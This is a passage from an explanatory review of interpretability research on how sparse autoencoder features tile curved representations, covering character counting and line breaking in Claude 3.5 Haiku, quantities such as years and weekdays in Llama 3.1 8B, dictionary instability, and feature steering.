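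The paper also gives a second estimate, which it calls highly speculative. If the way language models improve with size reflects how common their variables are, published measurements of that improvement suggest an α of 0.07 or 0.34. With β at 0.05, a tenfold larger dictionary would find 9.6 times as many variables at the lower α, which makes the problem almost negligible, and 6.1 times as many at the higher α.

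Another check is to compare the features' decoder directions. If thousands of features tile a low-dimensional manifold, each should have a neighbour pointing almost the same way, with a cosine similarity close to 1. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model, nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions would be, but only a small fraction were extremely similar.

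Some of the dictionaries had a small group of between 10 and 100 features with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined this group in one dictionary of 262,000 features and found that the nearest neighbour was always dead, meaning that it did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens, so these pairs cannot be working tiles. Many of the live features in the group responded to single digits or single letters, both of which have a natural order. The researchers wonder whether the autoencoder began tiling a manifold during training before the sparsity penalty eliminated one feature of each pair.

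The check works best for manifolds of very few dimensions. On a circle, neighbours among 24 evenly spaced features have a cosine of 0.97. In eight dimensions, nearest neighbours have an average cosine of about 0.89 among 1,000 random directions and about 0.94 among 10,000. A search for cosines very close to 1 could therefore miss extensive tiling of the kind of manifold that gave the lowest β.

Decoder directions also reveal little about when features are active. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two features can have identical decoder directions and an activation similarity of zero, or perpendicular directions and an activation similarity of one, even if the reconstruction is perfect. Tuning curves test tiling more directly, but researchers must know which variable to plot.

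The results for InceptionV1 were less reassuring. Michaud and colleagues trained an L1 autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, and a meaningful fraction of the features had very high cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour. These features could be finely tiling variables such as curve orientation, or they could be duplicates, because the L1 penalty does not change when two identical features split the activation of one. An L0 penalty would count two active features instead of one.

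Dalili and Mahdavi's theory suggests that exact duplicates should not last if the variable has several dimensions, because turning one copy slightly towards another direction lowers the L1 loss. This does not apply to a one-dimensional variable, which has no other useful direction for the copy to turn towards. Plotting activity against orientation for each pair of similar features would help distinguish tiles from copies.

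Dalili and Mahdavi also grouped similar decoder directions in published dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. They compared the number of features in each group with the number of dimensions needed to capture 80% of the group's variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. These ratios are far below thousands of tiles per variable, but a median is weak evidence about the largest groups, and the model predicts that endless tiling would occur mainly in a few very common variables.

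Evidence from the growth of whole dictionaries is similarly indirect. Zaher and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error of 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders and found that the benefit of adding features varied by layer. In layers left out of the fit, the geometry of the activations, especially their curvature, predicted this benefit better than layer depth did. Geometry therefore affects how dictionaries grow, but the reconstruction error combines all variables, so it cannot be used to determine how many features any one of them received.

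Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders are in the harmful regime. Their allocation model simplifies considerably. It assumes orthogonal subspaces, but the subspaces cannot all be orthogonal in a network that uses superposition. The model also excludes absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a broader one on some of the inputs the broader one should cover. Dorrell gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays off for "short" because another feature already covers that word. With absorption, the loss no longer splits neatly into one term per variable.

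The hollow and filled spheres are also extremes, and real variables may lie in between. Every token of a line has a character count, so the count's vectors may vary less in length than those of a concept that can be strongly or weakly present in a text. That would bring the count closer to the hollow case, where tiling continues. But the count features barely change as the dictionary grows, which is hard to reconcile with endless tiling.

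Michaud and colleagues did not know how ripples would affect the tiling. A rippled curve is one-dimensional, so a modest number of tiles could cover it, but it bends through many dimensions. If the 2d rule applied to the curve for 150 counts described earlier, which spans six dimensions, the loss would level off at about twelve features. The rule may not hold for such a curve, however, because it comes from experiments on data that fill every direction of their subspace, and a curve leaves most of those directions empty.

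## Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters in each line of text and represents the count along a rippled curve. Gurnee and colleagues (October 2025; archival version January 2026) found ten features that cover this curve, although their dictionary of 10 million features had ample room to tile it more finely.

### Breaking lines at a fixed width

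Language models train on a lot of text with a limited line width, such as source code, email archives and court rulings. Predicting the next token in such text includes predicting where each line ends. The text doesn't state the width, and each line break only gives bounds on it, because the last word fit and the next one would not have. The input doesn't include character counts either, because a model receives each token as a number from a fixed vocabulary.

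The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters that stops after the word "called", 42 characters into a line. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so Haiku predicts a line break. In a companion prompt the next word is "tin", which fits, and Haiku writes it. To get both right, the model needs the number of characters so far, the width of the earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of a word it has not yet written.

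To measure this systematically, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, ending each line at the last word boundary that fit. Haiku adapts to every width, and by the third line it predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability.

### Ten features for 150 counts

The dictionary was a weakly causal crosscoder, the multi-layer relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its first count features turned up in an attribution graph, a diagram of how features raise or lower each other's activity on one prompt. Two features active on "called" seemed to respond to the position in the line, one at counts of 35 to 55 and the other at 45 to 65. (Both were active at 42, so the second range must really begin a little below 45.)

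To find the rest of the family, the team averaged each feature's activation over all tokens with the same character count. They kept the ten features whose average differed greatly between counts and rose and fell smoothly. A feature for legal vocabulary would not qualify, because it is about equally active at every position in a line.

The ten tuning curves cover successive, overlapping ranges along the line, which is a discovery because the selection did not require it. Their smoothness is expected, since Gurnee and colleagues selected for smooth curves. The number ten is less certain because they describe the selection in words, without cut-off values.

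At most counts, two of the features are active, and the reconstruction uses two or three neighbouring features at a time. Features for higher counts also have wider activation ranges, plausibly because Haiku's estimate of the count gets less accurate as the line goes on. The model computes the count largely from the number of tokens and their typical length, and the errors add up. If the errors for separate tokens were independent, the typical error after 100 characters would be twice the error after 25. Narrow activation ranges near the end of a long line would then distinguish between counts that Haiku's estimate is too imprecise to separate.

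The averages are harder to interpret at high counts because fewer line widths contribute to them. In the synthetic text, a count of 40 occurs in lines of 23 different widths, while a count of 140 occurs in only three, and in all three the line is within ten characters of its limit. A feature whose tuning curve peaks there could be responding to high counts or to nearly full lines. The team also found features that respond to the same counts but most strongly at different line widths, a difference that averaging hides.

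### The curve behind the features

The team also examined how the model represents the count without using dictionary features. They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 mean vectors. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these vectors. The vectors form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three.

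The team then rebuilt each token's vector from the ten count features alone and averaged the results in the same way. The rebuilt curve stays close to the original, with slight kinks near the ten decoder directions. These kinks are expected because the reconstruction moves there from the plane of one pair of directions to the plane of the next.

The 95% figure applies to averages, which leave out most of the variation between tokens, including errors in Haiku's own estimate of the count. To measure how well single tokens represent the count, the team trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count, which together pick the most likely count from a token's vector. After layer 1, the probes' root mean square error was five characters. An error of this size is consistent with features whose ranges are at least twenty characters wide.

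### Why a good linear fit does not prove a one-line code

A much simpler linear probe, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, also works well. After layer 1, it reaches an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Given the mix of counts in the synthetic text, that corresponds to a typical error of about four characters. This fit does not establish that Haiku stores the count along a straight line.

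But the probe shows only that the vectors move steadily along some direction as the count grows, and vectors on a curve can do that too. For example, a helix of radius 1 could complete a turn every 50 counts and rise by a total of 1 over all 150. A probe that uses only the height would predict the count perfectly. Yet neighbouring counts are 0.126 apart around the circle and only 0.007 apart in height, so nearly all of the distance between 42 and 43 lies in the dimensions that the probe doesn't use.

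A probe can also find a different direction from the one the network uses. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a small attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000. A linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² of 0.981, but its direction was 78 degrees from the main direction the model uses to compare numbers. Swapping only the part of a number's vector along the comparison direction often changed how long the model treated that number as the largest, but almost never changed which number it reported. Swapping the rest of the vector did the opposite. This model orders numbers using a straight component of the curve and identifies them using the remaining dimensions.

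### Changing the count inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the curve representing the character count to break lines. At one early layer, they removed the count subspace, which is spanned by the leading principal components of the mean vectors, from the residual stream. For comparison, they removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Removing the count subspace greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise.

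Under superposition, other concepts might share those dimensions, so removing the dimensions could damage much more than the count. The small effect on other tokens suggests that there was no such damage on a large scale. The team adds that the count is present at almost every token, which leaves less room for other concepts in the same subspace.

They also changed the count to specific values in the aluminum prompt. They subtracted the mean vector for the true count, 42, from the activity on "called" and added the mean vector for another count. They did this at three neighbouring early layers, and set the count on the preceding word, "also", six lower so that the two would agree. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vectors was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. By arithmetic, "aluminum" should fit on the line when the count is 40 or less.

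Both experiments test the curve more than the ten features. They act on a subspace that the team derived from mean vectors, so the results would be the same if the dictionary had divided the curve into eight or fifteen features.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku determines whether a line is nearly full by comparing the character count at the current token with the width of earlier lines. It stores that width on the newline tokens, using a separate family of overlapping features and a separate curve. Attention heads make the comparison. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to produce a query, and earlier tokens' vectors by another to produce keys. It then takes information mainly from the tokens whose keys have the largest inner products with the query.

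In the residual stream, the probe directions for a character count and a line width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. The matrices of certain attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, raise this peak to almost 1 and shift it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is almost as long as the earlier ones, whatever their width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such alignment.

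The same offset works at every count only if a single matrix can slide the whole curve along itself. This is possible for the hypothetical six-dimensional curve from the first section, which winds around three circles at different rates. Moving every count forward by five out of 150 turns the first circle by 12 degrees, the second by 24 and the third by 36, and one matrix can make all three turns.

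Most strongly bent curves cannot slide along themselves in this way, but Haiku's curve is close to one built from circles, which can. Approximating it with circular components captures at most 10% less variance than using the same number of principal components, which capture as much variance as possible.

This comparison would not work on a straight line, where the product of count and width keeps rising, but the curve is not always needed in other models and tasks. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, picks the larger of two numbers. The numbers also lie on a curve in that model, but swapping the component along a single direction was enough to change its choice.

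The difference may come from where the comparison happens. In Qwen, an attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, and neurons then compare the two. A neuron can apply a threshold to a weighted sum, so a straight line is enough. Haiku's boundary heads compare the two numbers within the attention score, where only an inner product is available. (Qwen's neurons divide up the range too. Some respond only to limited ranges of numbers, and neurons in the next layer combine their results.)

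### Attention heads as tiles

Haiku has several boundary heads, usually in sets of about three within a layer, and each head in a set has a different offset. The response curves of three of these heads overlap and peak at different numbers of characters remaining in the line, so the heads tile the characters remaining much as the features tile the character count.

A single attention head would leave some values ambiguous, since head 0's output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. Head 0's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20. Head 2's changes most between 5 and 15, and head 1's between 10 and 20, so together they distinguish values that head 0 confuses. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but the sum of the outputs forms a curve in two dimensions, with the values evenly spaced along it. Those two dimensions capture 92% of the variance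 in the heads' combined representation of the characters remaining.

The same two causal tests worked here. Removing the two-dimensional subspace mainly impaired line-break prediction, and replacing the mean vector for the true number of characters remaining with the one for a different number changed the prediction in the aluminum prompt.

These tiles are part of the model itself, like the curve neurons of InceptionV1, because attention heads are separate components with their own weights, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. Haiku therefore divides the characters remaining into overlapping ranges. This does not mean that the ten count features match ten components of the model, since the boundary heads tile a different quantity and each set contains far fewer than ten heads.

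Several attention heads also compute the character count together. Five heads in layer 0, the model's first layer, produce most of the initial estimate. Each head's output lies almost along a single ray, but the sum of their outputs forms a curve. A single head cannot add much curvature to its inputs because its output is a weighted combination of them after a linear transformation. The five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers.

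Each of these heads attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, with the switch coming at a different point for each head. One head, L0H1, attends to the newline for about four tokens, raising the estimate for counts of 5 to 20 and lowering it for 30 to 80. After that, it defaults to a count of about 40, which it adjusts down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long. The heads in layer 1 do something similar, but they can also use the first estimate to produce a sharper one.

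In listings of code changes, the string "@@" can mark a place where it makes sense to restart the count, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. To test this account of the heads further, the team inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and Haiku failed to predict the line break.

To find out whether any odd string would disrupt the line-break prediction, the researchers tested 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these looked like code or delimiters. Many of the most disruptive strings also drew the heads' attention away from its usual targets, which supports the proposed mechanism.

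Attention heads in another model divide up a countdown in a similar way. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words. Three heads in layer 18 track how close the sentence is to its target length. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, another becomes active around the middle, and the third is strongest at the end.

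Dunefsky and colleagues also found that, on strings of random characters, the target length and the current position lie on aligned curves with the same ringing as in Haiku. Two of the three heads match each position with a target length roughly equal to it, while the third matches early positions with longer targets. The evidence for tiling is more observational than in Haiku. The team used interventions to find the layer at which the model last uses the target length, but identified the heads and their ranges from the size of the heads' outputs.

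### The decision to break the line

In its late layers, Haiku combines the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity there for each number of characters remaining, from 1 to 15, and separately for each next-word length over the same range. The two sets of mean vectors lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so adding one vector from each set keeps the two values separate. A flat boundary divides the sums for combinations that require a line break from the rest.

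A boundary in three dimensions of this representation predicts real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Given one position that comes before a line break and one that doesn't, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because Haiku sometimes predicts the wrong next word.

The representations of both quantities bend only moderately, which the team attributes to the short range. At this stage, the dictionary also contains features that respond to the combination of the two. Some are active only when the expected word is too long for the space left and make a line break more likely, while others are active when the word just fits and make a break less likely.

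### Two descriptions and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. The count can be described by which features are active and in what proportion, or by a position on the curve. In the geometric description, distance from the origin indicates the model's confidence in its estimate. The curve rebuilt from the ten features closely matches the original, which supports this view, except for the kinks and anything else the reconstruction misses.

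The computation is much simpler to describe with curves than with features. If ten features covered the line width, as ten cover the character count, describing one boundary head would take a table of 100 weights, one for each pair of a width feature and a count feature, and three heads would take 300. With the curves, each head needs little more than one number, its offset. The team calls the extra burden of the feature description a "complexity tax". Each entry in the table may be correct, but the table obscures the simple rotation that produces all of them.

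The curve also helped the team correctly predict that there was more than one boundary head. After finding the first, they reasoned that a single head could not produce enough curvature in the output. This would have been harder to predict from a list of separate features.

To draw the curve, however, researchers must know the underlying variable and label every token with its value, which is easy for a character count but hard for most concepts. The team relied on features alone for the parts of the computation that concern the meaning of the text, such as the choice of "aluminum".

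The researchers did not know the right variables for line-breaking at first. They began with probes and interventions, without looking at features, and made little progress. They had not separated the character count from the line width, and some of their probes targeted a mixture of line width and token position that the model does not represent cleanly. They also did not expect to find the width only on newline tokens. An attribution graph then linked a feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters with a feature for current counts of 35 to 50, which pointed the researchers to both variables and to the heads that compare them.

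Even then, the features were not easy to interpret. The team saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but couldn't tell how they differed from reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear only when the team plotted the features' activity against known counts in the synthetic text. Automatic labels also often missed what features do in counting in T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which uses the same line-wrapping set-up.

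## Years, weekdays and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B

Haiku's ten count features cover one quantity in one dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues studied nine quantities in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, using several types of autoencoder. For each quantity, they collected texts in which little else varies. The temperature set has 150 sentences of the form "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". The other sets vary a year, a person's age, the day of the week, a colour, a place, or the formality, length or political leaning of a text.

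The team recorded the layer 19 residual stream at the last token of each text. The leading principal components show ordered shapes: roughly a line for temperature and age, a circle for weekdays, a helix for years and a curved bowl for colours. Some of these shapes affect the model's output. When the team moved the residual stream in small steps from its average for one temperature to its average for the next, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly.

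### Three ways to cover a manifold

One number specifies a position on a circle or a helix, but the smallest flat space that contains the curve has two dimensions for a circle and three for a helix. If k is the dimension of that flat space, compact capture means that a fixed group of at most k features reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a chosen error.

Shattering and dilution both use more features than that. In shattering, each feature covers its own patch of the manifold, while in dilution several features are active at every point and the active set changes gradually across the manifold.

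To tell these cases apart in data, Bhalla and colleagues estimate a coupling for each pair of features. It is positive if the two are active together more often than the states of all other features would lead one to expect, and negative if they are active together less often. For a group of features, ρ is the number of positive pairs minus the number of negative pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. A threshold τ between 0 and 1 then separates the regimes:

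| Regime | Size of the group | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About k | τ or higher |
| Shattering | Much larger than k | −τ or lower |
| Dilution | Much larger than k | Between −τ and τ |

The classification of a tiling can depend on τ. If n features lie in a row, with positive couplings between neighbours and negative couplings between all other pairs, then ρ = 4/n − 1. For ten features, ρ is −0.6, which is classified as shattering if τ is 0.5 and as dilution if τ is 0.7. Haiku's count features may fit this pattern, since two neighbouring features are active for most counts. With twenty features and the same pattern of overlap, ρ falls to −0.8, so dividing a curve more finely moves the tiling towards shattering.

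### When a dictionary has to capture a manifold compactly

Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture follows under certain conditions, mainly a limit on the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions. Suppose that k features exactly span the manifold's flat space and that μ is below 1/(2k − 1). If the dictionary reconstructs the manifold with a small error, those k features alone can reconstruct it with an error of the same order. When all the decoder directions differ enough, no other combination of features can replace those k, so a good reconstruction has to use them.

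For k = 6, the number of dimensions of Haiku's count curve, the bound is 1/11, or about 0.09. Any two decoder directions must then be at least 85 degrees apart. Closely spaced tiles are separated by much smaller angles, because neighbours have to point in similar directions to cover adjacent stretches of the curve. Even on a plain circle, neighbours among eight evenly spaced features have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

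A single surplus feature is enough to break the condition. If seven directions share a six-dimensional space, some pair must have a cosine with absolute value at least 1/6, or about 0.17. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries that have not tiled the manifold, and it doesn't show that training will produce such a dictionary. Compact capture is still possible when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

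The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks one direction at a time and recalculates the activations after each choice. Unlike most sparse autoencoders, this procedure can use negative activations. With only non-negative activations, two perpendicular features can exactly reconstruct only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin and account for half of its variance, which is why Michaud and colleagues' synthetic circle needed four features.

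### Forty-eight known manifolds

To find out which regime training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built data from known manifolds. They made six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments, and placed all 48 at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each data point is the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size so that the largest would not take up most of the dictionary.

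They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on two million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 active features. For each manifold, they selected a few features whose decoder directions explained as much of its variance as possible, switched off all the others, and measured how well the selected ones reconstructed the manifold's true contribution. A nearly perfect score with only k features would mean that the autoencoder had captured the manifold compactly.

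The score was highest with about four active features and fell with fewer or more. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared the same features. The paper also calls this shattering, although it defines shattering as dividing a manifold into separate patches, which these features do not do. When more were active, many redundant features responded to each point, resulting in dilution.

The best number of active features was four, which is oddly low. The four manifolds in a data point average 2.6 dimensions each, or about ten in total, but four active features allow only one per manifold. Grouping the features by their couplings gave the cleanest groups when roughly 8 to 16 were active, which suggests a higher number. The experiment supports the idea of a middle range, but the range differs between the two measures.

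The benchmark is also easier than a language model in one respect. Its 48 manifolds have 126 dimensions in total, so they could fit in the 128-dimensional space without overlapping, unlike the concepts in a network that uses superposition.

Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the type of dictionary makes a large difference. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries whose basic unit is a block of several directions that switch on or off together and can have negative activations. On a similar synthetic mixture, these dictionaries recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. The score matches each manifold with one block, which favours methods that have blocks, but the result shows that a dictionary can learn to represent most of a manifold in a single block.

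In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves of every orientation, whereas each of Gorton's features covered only part of the range. Fel and colleagues conclude that the multiple features come from the autoencoder, not the network. That may be true of the dictionary's features, but the network's ten curve neurons divide up the orientations without a dictionary.

Blocks do not guarantee compact capture either. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) cites experiments by Jerpelea and Ananthram in which a block dictionary split one synthetic factor between two blocks.

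### Twenty-five dictionaries for Llama

For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text: L1, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number for each token. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that the smaller ones also have to reconstruct the activity.

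The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, which is 8 or 16 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. All types except L1, which has no fixed limit, had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active features. Of the 25 dictionaries listed, 16 explained more than 85% of the variance, and the team analysed only those.

Bhalla and colleagues then selected features for each manifold in the same way as in the synthetic test. The explained variance kept rising as they added features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the manifold's dimension. They take this as evidence of dilution.

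The levelling-off shows that no small group of features is enough, but a shattered manifold would also need many features. The evidence for dilution specifically is that couplings had mixed signs within groups and tuning curves overlapped heavily. Non-negative activations could also explain part of the excess, since they can double the number of features needed even for perfect compact capture. The published curve is an average over manifolds and autoencoders, so a few features could capture some manifolds well while others need far more.

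Unlike in the synthetic test, a manifold's true contribution to Llama's activity is unknown, so the Llama test depends on the prompts differing in little besides the quantity being tested. But the weekday prompts, for example, also vary the time of day.

### Features for years, decades and heat

For the years, the team plotted the ten strongest features of each autoencoder across 199 prompts. Many are active over a limited range of years, rise and fall smoothly, and overlap with others, much like the count features in Haiku. But most of the autoencoders also learned features for the last digit of the year, which are active once every ten years, and features that carry information about the decade.

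A feature for years ending in 7 is active for 1907, 1917, 1927 and so on, so it has no single activation range. It identifies a year only in combination with a decade feature. Ten digit features and twenty decade features are enough to distinguish 200 years.

Llama's tokenizer probably contributes to the repetition. It splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1987 becomes "198" and "7". A feature for the token "7" would activate every ten years whether or not the model places years on a curve. The decade features are harder to explain this way, because information about the decade has to reach the last token from an earlier one.

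The temperature features look more like ordinary tiles. In Goodfire's example, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the manifold, and one for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels describe topics rather than temperature ranges, so these features are probably also active on many sentences that don't give a temperature in degrees.

### Regions around the weekdays

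To map the space around the weekday manifold, the team sampled points in the first three principal components, ran each through an autoencoder and coloured it by its most active feature. Different features were strongest near different days, but the shape of the region where each feature dominated depended on the autoencoder's architecture. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, like slices of a cake, while L1 autoencoders divided it with flat boundaries.

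This fits the broader argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) that every type of autoencoder builds in assumptions about how a network arranges concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts the autoencoder can detect. The borders between the weekday regions therefore reflect the autoencoder at least as much as Llama.

Weekdays are the weakest of these examples of tiling because there are only seven of them, and a dictionary with a separate feature for each day would produce much the same plot. Years and temperatures have many more values than the plots have features, so a feature that covers a range of them is stronger evidence of tiling.

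### Finding groups without knowing the variable

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find manifolds without choosing a variable first, by grouping features according to their couplings. They recorded only whether each feature was active (+1) or inactive (−1), and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ab s_a s_b + Σ h_a s_a).

Here s is the list of feature states, and the first sum runs over all pairs. The number h_a accounts for how often feature a is active overall, and J_ab is the coupling between features a and b. If J_ab is zero, the state of a gives no further information about b once the states of all other features are known.

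The model reduces two problems with simply counting how often features are active together. A feature that is active on nearly every token will be active alongside every other feature, but a high h_a explains this without any coupling. Two features may also be active together only because a third tends to accompany both, in which case the coupling between them should be close to zero.

A positive coupling suggests that two features describe the same point together, either as coordinates in compact capture or as redundant features in dilution. A negative coupling suggests that they replace each other at different points, as tiles do in shattering. Either sign can indicate a shared manifold, so the method ignores the sign when grouping features. It then checks whether each group's activity has only a few main dimensions.

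Similarity between decoder directions is an unreliable way to group features, because features that describe the same variable can point in very different directions. The features that serve as coordinates in compact capture can be nearly perpendicular, and so can tiles from distant parts of a manifold. On a circle, two opposite tiles have a cosine of −1.

The team compared five measures of similarity on the three best features for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature). The Ising couplings and a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the groups most clearly. Decoder similarity and the correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them.

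This test is small, since nine features form 36 pairs and only nine of those lie within a manifold. The team had also used labelled data to choose the features. The success of the simpler measure suggests that the features within each group were often active together, because features that replaced one another would have had a conditional probability near zero. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about shattered manifolds, where the Ising model should have its greatest advantage.

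Negative couplings are hard to estimate for rare variables. If a year appears at 1% of tokens and ten features split those tokens evenly, each feature is active at 0.1% of tokens. Two independent features this rare would both be active about once in a million tokens, so it takes many millions of tokens to tell mutual exclusion from chance.

The team then applied the method to a BatchTopK dictionary with 32,768 features and found separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias, all of which they already knew about. They also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. This result is a good lead, but showing that the model uses this manifold would require an intervention like the one the team carried out for temperature.

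Bhalla and colleagues themselves regard grouping features after training as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups. In the experiments in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), adding an adjective to a noun could switch off many of the features active for the noun alone, so which members of a group are active can depend on the surrounding words as well as on the variable's value.

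### Does tiling explain unstable dictionaries?

Bhalla and colleagues attribute differences between training runs to the fact that a manifold can be tiled in many equally good ways. A comparison of their own dictionaries across architectures fits this explanation, since the decoder directions matched poorly but the activations on the points of a single manifold matched well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested a similar idea on GPT-2 with dictionaries that differed only in their starting points. Features that rarely reappeared across runs still spanned similar subspaces in each run. The team reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of the true features lay in the same plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane much better than they recovered the individual features.

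The tiling explanation relies on a similar mechanism, but the unstable features in GPT-2 do not look much like tiles. Most were rare and responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Together they had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768 in the residual stream, so they were not all variations on a few simple curves. L1 autoencoders, whose training objective clearly favors tiling, had almost no unstable features.

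The L1 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the matching rule was loose. A feature counted as reappearing if another run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, which allows a difference of up to about 45 degrees. If one run placed eight tiles around a circle and another placed them half a step further round, every tile would still have a match. The measure therefore misses many differences between tilings of simple curves, and the instability it detects must come mostly from other sources, such as higher-dimensional manifolds. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not account for every unstable feature.

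*Aligned Training* (2026) identifies two sources of instability unrelated to curved manifolds. A feature's encoder and decoder weights can change scale in ways that cancel out, and they can point in different directions because training adjusts them separately. Tying them more closely made dictionaries from different runs more alike.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also improved stability with small changes to the architecture and training. Their dictionaries approximately met a condition under which small groups of decoder directions behave almost as if perpendicular. Closely spaced tiles would violate this condition, so these dictionaries probably contained few of them.

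Tiling is thus a plausible cause of some instability, but the evidence does not support it as the general explanation.

### Does it explain brittle steering?

Researchers can steer a model by adding a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, or by holding the feature's activation at a chosen value, but the results are often unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is because a single feature describes only one patch of the manifold, so pushing along its direction moves the model's activations off the manifold.

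Suppose the values lie on a circle of radius 1, with the current value at 0 degrees and the chosen tile pointing to 90 degrees. Adding the tile's direction with a strength of 1 turns the vector only to 45 degrees and makes it 1.41 times as long as it should be. Turning it to 80 degrees takes a strength of 5.7, which makes the vector almost six times its proper length. To reach the new value without leaving the circle, one also has to remove the old value, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they changed the character count in Haiku.

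Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they replaced the model's activations with points along this curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. When they instead used points along a straight line between two averages, probability jumped between days that were not adjacent, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day.

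If weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, Tuesday and Friday are 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre. Activity there is not typical of any weekday. This is good evidence that leaving the manifold causes trouble, but the team steered between averages and did not use a sparse autoencoder, so the experiment cannot show how often feature steering fails for this reason.

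Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered models with features. Existing methods choose the features whose activity differs most between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. The new method uses the same number of features, but includes some close neighbours of the top-ranked ones, meaning features with similar decoder directions. In tests on two models, this raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, by a median of only 1.2 percentage points and a maximum of 4.5.

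Including neighbours should help somewhat under tiling, but also under ordinary feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. The tasks concerned sentiment, toxic language and conflicting knowledge, none of which the team had shown to form a manifold, so they don't help distinguish the two explanations.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 single features in each of four models. Crowding among decoder directions was the leading predictor of side effects in GPT-2 small, but not in every model. In Pythia 70M, the best predictor of unintended changes to other features was the steered feature's direct effect on the output words. If tiling were the main problem, one might also expect features in crowded parts of the dictionary to cause the most side effects in every model.

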